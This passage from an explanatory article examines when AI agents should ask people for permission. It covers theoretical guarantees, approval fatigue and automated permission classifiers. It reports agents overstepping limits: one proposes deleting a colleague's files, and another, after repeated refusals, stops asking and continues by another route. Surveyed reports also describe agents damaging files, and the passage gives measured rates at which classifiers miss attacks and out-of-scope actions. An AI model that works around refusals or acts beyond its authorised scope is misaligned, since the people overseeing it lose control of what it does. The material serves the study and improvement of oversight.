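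The model also assumes local generalisation, meaning that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, copying the mentor's action from another situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can achieve this aim in general. Any agent whose questions become rare will almost certainly cause a catastrophe on some problems, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right answer, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another.

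For example, suppose an agent faces a million situations in 30,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. At least 29,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of the situations there, or roughly 480,000 times. With L = 1, each wrong guess can carry an average risk of 1 in 120,000 under local generalisation. These risks add up to about 4, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly exp(−4), or 2%.

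Questions can become rare if the mentor follows a rule that is simple enough to learn from examples. A manager who approves any purchase below a fixed amount follows such a rule, and a few questions near the limit reveal it. A manager with a separate, unpredictable view of each of 30,000 suppliers does not. The algorithm in Plaut and colleagues knows the class of rules the mentor might be following and works in three steps:

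1. It sometimes asks at random and gives more weight to the rules that match the mentor's answers.
2. In each situation, it chooses a rule according to these weights and looks up the action that the rule recommends.
3. If the mentor has never given that answer in a similar situation, it asks before acting.

The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity check limits how much harm a wrong action can do. The agent does not need to know L, but it needs a reliable way to tell whether a situation is familiar. This is hard for an agent that works with text, because a command that deletes a test database may differ by one word from a command that deletes the real one, and the agent has to treat them as very different.

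The original result concerns only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might do without doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor while its questions become rare, even if some actions are irreversible and it cannot start again. To show why the agent needs help, the paper gives an example with two unlabelled actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot safely find out which is which on its own, but it can by asking a single question.

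"Rare" may take a very long time. In the 2024 bound, the share of situations in which the agent asks shrinks like T to the power −1/(4n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The 2025 paper improves the exponent for avoiding catastrophe to −1/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shares after a million situations are:

| Dimensions | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
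|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten dimensions, the improved bound reaches 10% only after 10²² situations. These are worst-case upper bounds, and real agents may need far fewer questions, but the theorems do not guarantee that a general office agent's rate of questions will fall noticeably while it is in use.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Result | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the human | What else it assumes | Does it limit questions? |
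|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Deferring is never worse than acting alone | Chooses rationally, and answers are free | The agent's uncertainty is accurate | No |
| Overman and Bayati, least oversight | No unsafe actions | Checks whenever the policy requires it | A known set of unsafe actions and an available safe policy | Yes, to the lowest cost that keeps the agent safe |
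| Ren and colleagues | A target success rate | Answers correctly | New tasks resemble the calibration tasks | No, it minimises the average shortlist if confidence is accurate |
| Feng and colleagues | A limit on the average rate of harmful actions carried out | Confirms only harmless actions, if the limit is to cover confirmed actions too | Correct harm labels, and similar or properly reweighted data | No |
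| Plaut and colleagues | Nearly the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Is always available and acts safely | A learnable rule and a reliable measure of similarity | Yes, in the long run |

The guarantees also differ in what they cover. The conformal guarantees hold on average over tasks or actions, so they allow occasional disasters. The least-oversight theorem rules out unsafe actions on every run, but only for the best pair of policies, which training may not find. The catastrophe theorem covers the whole period of learning, but only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may too.

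For the office agent, conformal calibration is the most practical of these methods, since a few hundred labelled tasks are enough to set a threshold for ordinary work such as bookings. For wiping drives, a guarantee of one error in 10,000 would need at least 9,999 calibration tasks, so a rule that the agent always asks first is simpler. Calibration also cannot ensure that the agent asks rarely, because vague instructions or a poor model can make it ask on almost every task.

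## When the human is busy or stops reading

Most of the guarantees above depend on the person answering promptly and correctly. A real user may be in a meeting, have several agents waiting, or click "approve" without reading. A late answer holds up the work or arrives after the agent has built on a wrong guess. Approving a request without reading it can do more damage, because the agent then has permission for something nobody considered.

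### Several agents sharing one person

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang model a manager whose agents each arrange one purchase and lack one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can either search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question. The manager is available in any period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. A question stays open until the manager answers it or the agent finds the fact and withdraws the question.

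The aim is to minimise the total of four costs: w for each period that a task remains unfinished, c for each search, κ for each question sent, and η for each answer. κ covers the interruption and η covers the time the manager spends replying, so a withdrawn question incurs only κ.

Suppose an agent has sent its question, has no other work, and finds the manager unavailable. Another search is worthwhile if

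q × (η + w/a) > c

where q is the chance that the search succeeds. Success saves the manager's reply and an average wait of 1/a periods. If w and η are 1, c is 0.1 and the manager is available half the time, the agent should keep searching while q is above 3.3%. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the fact, so q falls and the agent eventually just waits.

An agent that still has other work may do better to ask early. Suppose that sending a question also costs 1, that the records have a 50% chance of containing the fact, and that one search is enough to find out. The expected total costs are:

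| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the manager is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | **3.10** | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | **3.55** |

When the agent has no other work, searching first delays nothing and may spare the manager a question. When it has other work, searching uses a period it could have spent on that work, whereas the manager can reply while the agent works. Under the better policy for the busier agent, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, so a developer who judged the agent by how seldom it asks would choose the worse policy.

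Letting agents withdraw their questions can have the same effect. If the busier agent had to stop searching once it asked, its best policy would be to search first, at 3.60. In a wider set of simulated cases, the option to withdraw always lowered the total cost, but in 19–40% of them it also increased the number of answers the manager gave.

The right order for answering questions depends on the whole queue. Suppose the manager is always available, three agents have nothing left to do but find their missing facts, and searching and asking cost very little:

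| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records contain the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, the manager should answer B first, for an expected total of 7.36 instead of 7.65, because A will probably find its fact while the manager deals with B, which leaves the manager free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score computed from each task alone can give the right order in both. The one-step rule with a fixed penalty per question has the same weakness, because the penalty should include the delay that the question causes to the other agents in the queue.

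Calculating the best plan for a whole queue quickly becomes impractical, since the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The paper's substitute, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, solves the problem exactly for each task and each pair of tasks. It then puts a price on sharing the manager:

price for a pair = cost when both tasks share one manager − cost when each has its own

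Suppose two agents can only wait for the manager, who is available half the time, and their delays cost 4 and 1 per period. The manager should answer the more urgent question first, so the other agent waits an average of two extra periods at a cost of 1 each, and the price is 2. Like a multiplier, this is a shadow price on a limited resource, but it changes with the queue. In each period, the policy chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. The policy is optimal when at most two facts are missing, and it costs at most twice the optimum when only the manager can supply the missing facts.

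In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, the policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. On average, its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

The 18–31% saving overstates the benefit of coordination because the policies used for comparison are crude. A policy that weighed searching, working and asking for each task, but ignored that the tasks shared a manager, had an average cost only 1.24% above the optimum. Most of the saving therefore came from making sensible choices within each task. Coordination matters more in longer queues. Compared with the policy that ignored sharing, it saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. It also relies on a good estimate of the manager's availability. When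 the estimate was 20 percentage points too low, the cost was up to 10% above the optimum, and ignoring the shared manager gave slightly better results on average.

A case study used real language-model agents, which had to pick a supplier from documents that included superseded quotes and irrelevant records. Coordination helped most when the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive. In that setting, it saved an average of 11.2% over the policy that ignored sharing, compared with 0–2.5% in the other three settings. Each setting had only ten sets of four purchases, and the 11.2% saving had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

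The agents made no errors, and the manager was a script that always gave the correct answer. The agents could not guess a missing fact and repair the mistake later. The study therefore shows how to schedule questions an agent has to resolve, but does not test whether an agent would recognise that it needs to ask.

### Answers that arrive too late

In that model, the penalty for waiting grows at a constant rate, and the work an agent does in the meantime is never wasted. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures what happens when an agent carries on without information it needs. The researchers removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of steps. The agent could not ask for it earlier. The experiment covered 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs.

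The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the agent did not know what to produce, and "input" means it did not know which data to use.

| When the information arrived | Tool tasks, goal | Tool tasks, input | Software tasks, goal | Software tasks, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
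| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

The paper concludes that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, while clarifying the input keeps some value until about halfway. The tool tasks support the early loss for goals better than they support the difference between goals and inputs, because about a quarter of the early benefit remained for both after 30% of the steps. On the software tasks, even very late clarification was better than none. On a third benchmark, simulated office work, the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference. Each column of results rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact cutoffs could easily shift. The broader finding, that early answers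 usually help more and that the rate of decline depends on the task, is more reliable.

When the human is busy, an answer's usefulness depends on when it arrives rather than when the agent asked. If the agent asks after 10% of its steps and gets a reply after 50%, the reply is only as useful as any answer received at 50%. An agent should therefore send questions about the goal before it starts, and begin with work that will be useful whatever the answer.

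Models did not do this unprompted. In 300 further sessions where agents could ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old, and later ones may time their questions better.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is mainly a problem for permission requests, because a person can approve one with a single click without reading it. They can hardly answer a question like "Which of the two files do you mean?" without reading it.

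Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because they often ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reports a 97.1% approval rate for one week's use of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users had switched the prompts off from the start in 13.4% of sessions.

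A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97%. A better test is whether people catch the dangerous requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they do object to some proposals, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

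These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and the company published them to explain why it was making automated review the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with real work to lose. Those who clicked through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the beginning, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall. Comparing only dangerous commands also favours a strict checker, because one that blocked everything would score 100%.

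Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the testers' failures, because they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use these tools at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as similar requests kept coming.

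Attention also varied with the stakes. Three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they look harder at requests they did not expect. These figures are self-reported, and a dangerous command may not look dangerous.

### Fewer prompts or better ones

If scrutiny falls with each prompt, asking less can make an agent safer. Suppose five dangerous requests come up during a long session. If they come after dozens of harmless prompts, a reviewer with the testers' late catch rate of 5% stops 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 of them on average. If the harmless prompts disappear and the rate stays at 17%, the reviewer stops 0.85. The benefit depends on which prompts disappear:

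| Dangerous requests shown | Harmless prompts | Share caught | Number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Many | 5% | 0.25 |
| 5 of 5 | Few | 17% | 0.85 |
| 2 of 5 | Few | 17% | 0.34 |
| 1 of 5 | Few | 17% | 0.17 |

Removing only the harmless prompts more than triples the number of dangerous requests the person catches. If the filter also hides four of the five dangerous requests, the person catches fewer than with no filter. A question budget can therefore improve safety as well as save time, provided the agent uses it to ask about the dangerous requests.

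Two simulations suggest that asking less often can help when reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assumes a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then gets two percentage points worse with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The safest policy sent 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assumes a different pattern of fatigue and finds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. Neither simulation used data on how real reviewers tire.

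Yan's experiment with people did not find the expected benefit. Participants with automated review saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, but they blocked a slightly smaller share of the unnecessary actions, even though they still saw all of them. No one saw more than 18 prompts, which may be too few to cause much fatigue, since the lowest rate in Anthropic's trial came after 50. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will use the attention they save to examine the remaining requests.

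Asking fewer questions cannot make up for a reviewer who misses most errors. Even in the best row of the table, more than four of the five dangerous requests get through. The office agent's total loss of 28 under the one-step rule assumed that a question always prevents the mistake. If the user caught only 17% of errors on dangerous tasks, the total would be 443.

The content of a prompt matters too. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what each action would do. The share of unwanted actions they stopped was much larger than the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. The people and tasks also differed, so the wording may not explain the gap. Real prompts often show only a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them.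 In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. For instance, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code that file contains to run.

Another way to cut prompts is to limit the damage an action can do. In a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, commands cannot reach outside files or networks without permission, so the agent can run them without asking. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The sandbox has to be set up correctly, and it cannot help with tasks that must change something outside it, such as booking a flight.

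### Automated review

In automated review, a second model, called the classifier, reads most requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, simple rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing code within the project, and the classifier checks the rest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post on an earlier version, describes a fast first check that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second check that reconsiders what the first blocked. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to approve an action.

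If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. The user is therefore interrupted little during ordinary work but is still consulted when actions are repeatedly blocked.

The published error rates vary with the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far | 17% |
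| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The 1,053 commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, before improvements | 12% |
| The same collection of attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The first two rows describe the earlier version of the classifier, which also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes because it comes from real sessions, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Part of the last row comes from attacks Anthropic had seen while improving the classifier. On a separate set of attacks it had not seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

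Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the trial's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

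Giri and Raina report that during a week of internal use at Amazon, rules settled about 70% of the Kiro agent's actions and a language model reviewed the other 30%. The model approved roughly 97% of those, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. Its review therefore produced about six prompts per 1,000 agent actions. Giri and Raina do not report how many unsafe actions the model approved, so these figures show that the review reduces interruptions but not that it makes the agent safer.

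### Where the judgement goes

Automated review may move the need for judgement elsewhere rather than remove it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that when people stop watching each step, the work of checking passes to the software around the agent and to whoever sets its rules. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described the tools agents could use, but only four clearly described independent checks on the results, and only two clearly described ways to recover from mistakes. Developers may have safeguards that they don't describe publicly.

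The reply is correct, but the judgement can still improve when it is moved. Someone who writes a rule in advance has time to think and can test it on thousands of past actions. The classifier also performed as well late in a session as early on. But a flaw in a widely used classifier can affect every customer, while a tired user's mistake affects one session. The classifier may also share the agent's blind spots, particularly when both come from the same company.

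Some judgements are hard to hand over from a human to an automated checker. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose files it could delete. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

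Across the tasks, the three checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have allowed, and stronger models did not reliably help. The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, and 132 of these 143 actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checkers could not have known about it.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and gave the checkers the same actions again:

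| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope in one sentence at the start reduced both kinds of error, which is rare because a stricter checker normally blocks more permitted actions too. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, they also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stating the scope helped more than using a stronger checker, but the researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, and real users would leave things out.

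This result fits with Anthropic's trial. The trial's commands were obviously dangerous, and the testers added almost nothing to the classifier, refusing only six commands that it would have allowed. Yang and colleagues used commands that looked ordinary but affected the wrong objects, and only the user knew which objects were right. Anthropic's engineering post describes the same weakness. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history.

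An automated checker can therefore compare an action with the permission record, but its approval cannot add permissions to it. The checker also needs to treat the record as a limit. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them. For 15 of those approvals, its written reasons mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. The checker let limited risk make up for missing permission, as it would if lack of authority were just a penalty to weigh against other factors.

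Past approvals are a poor substitute for a stated scope. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. If a system learned from such approvals, a tired user would authorise more and more without deciding to. Refusals can be just as unclear. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and found another way to continue. The interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people refuse either a single action or the whole approach, so that "do not read my password file" can also rule out every other way of getting the password.

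Some users already divide the work between the classifier and themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article for Anthropic, describes an engineer who uses auto mode for routine jobs but checks every action by hand when the agent works on live systems, and another who checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but someone who chooses to inspect one important change has more reason to read it than a tester clicking through a long series of prompts.
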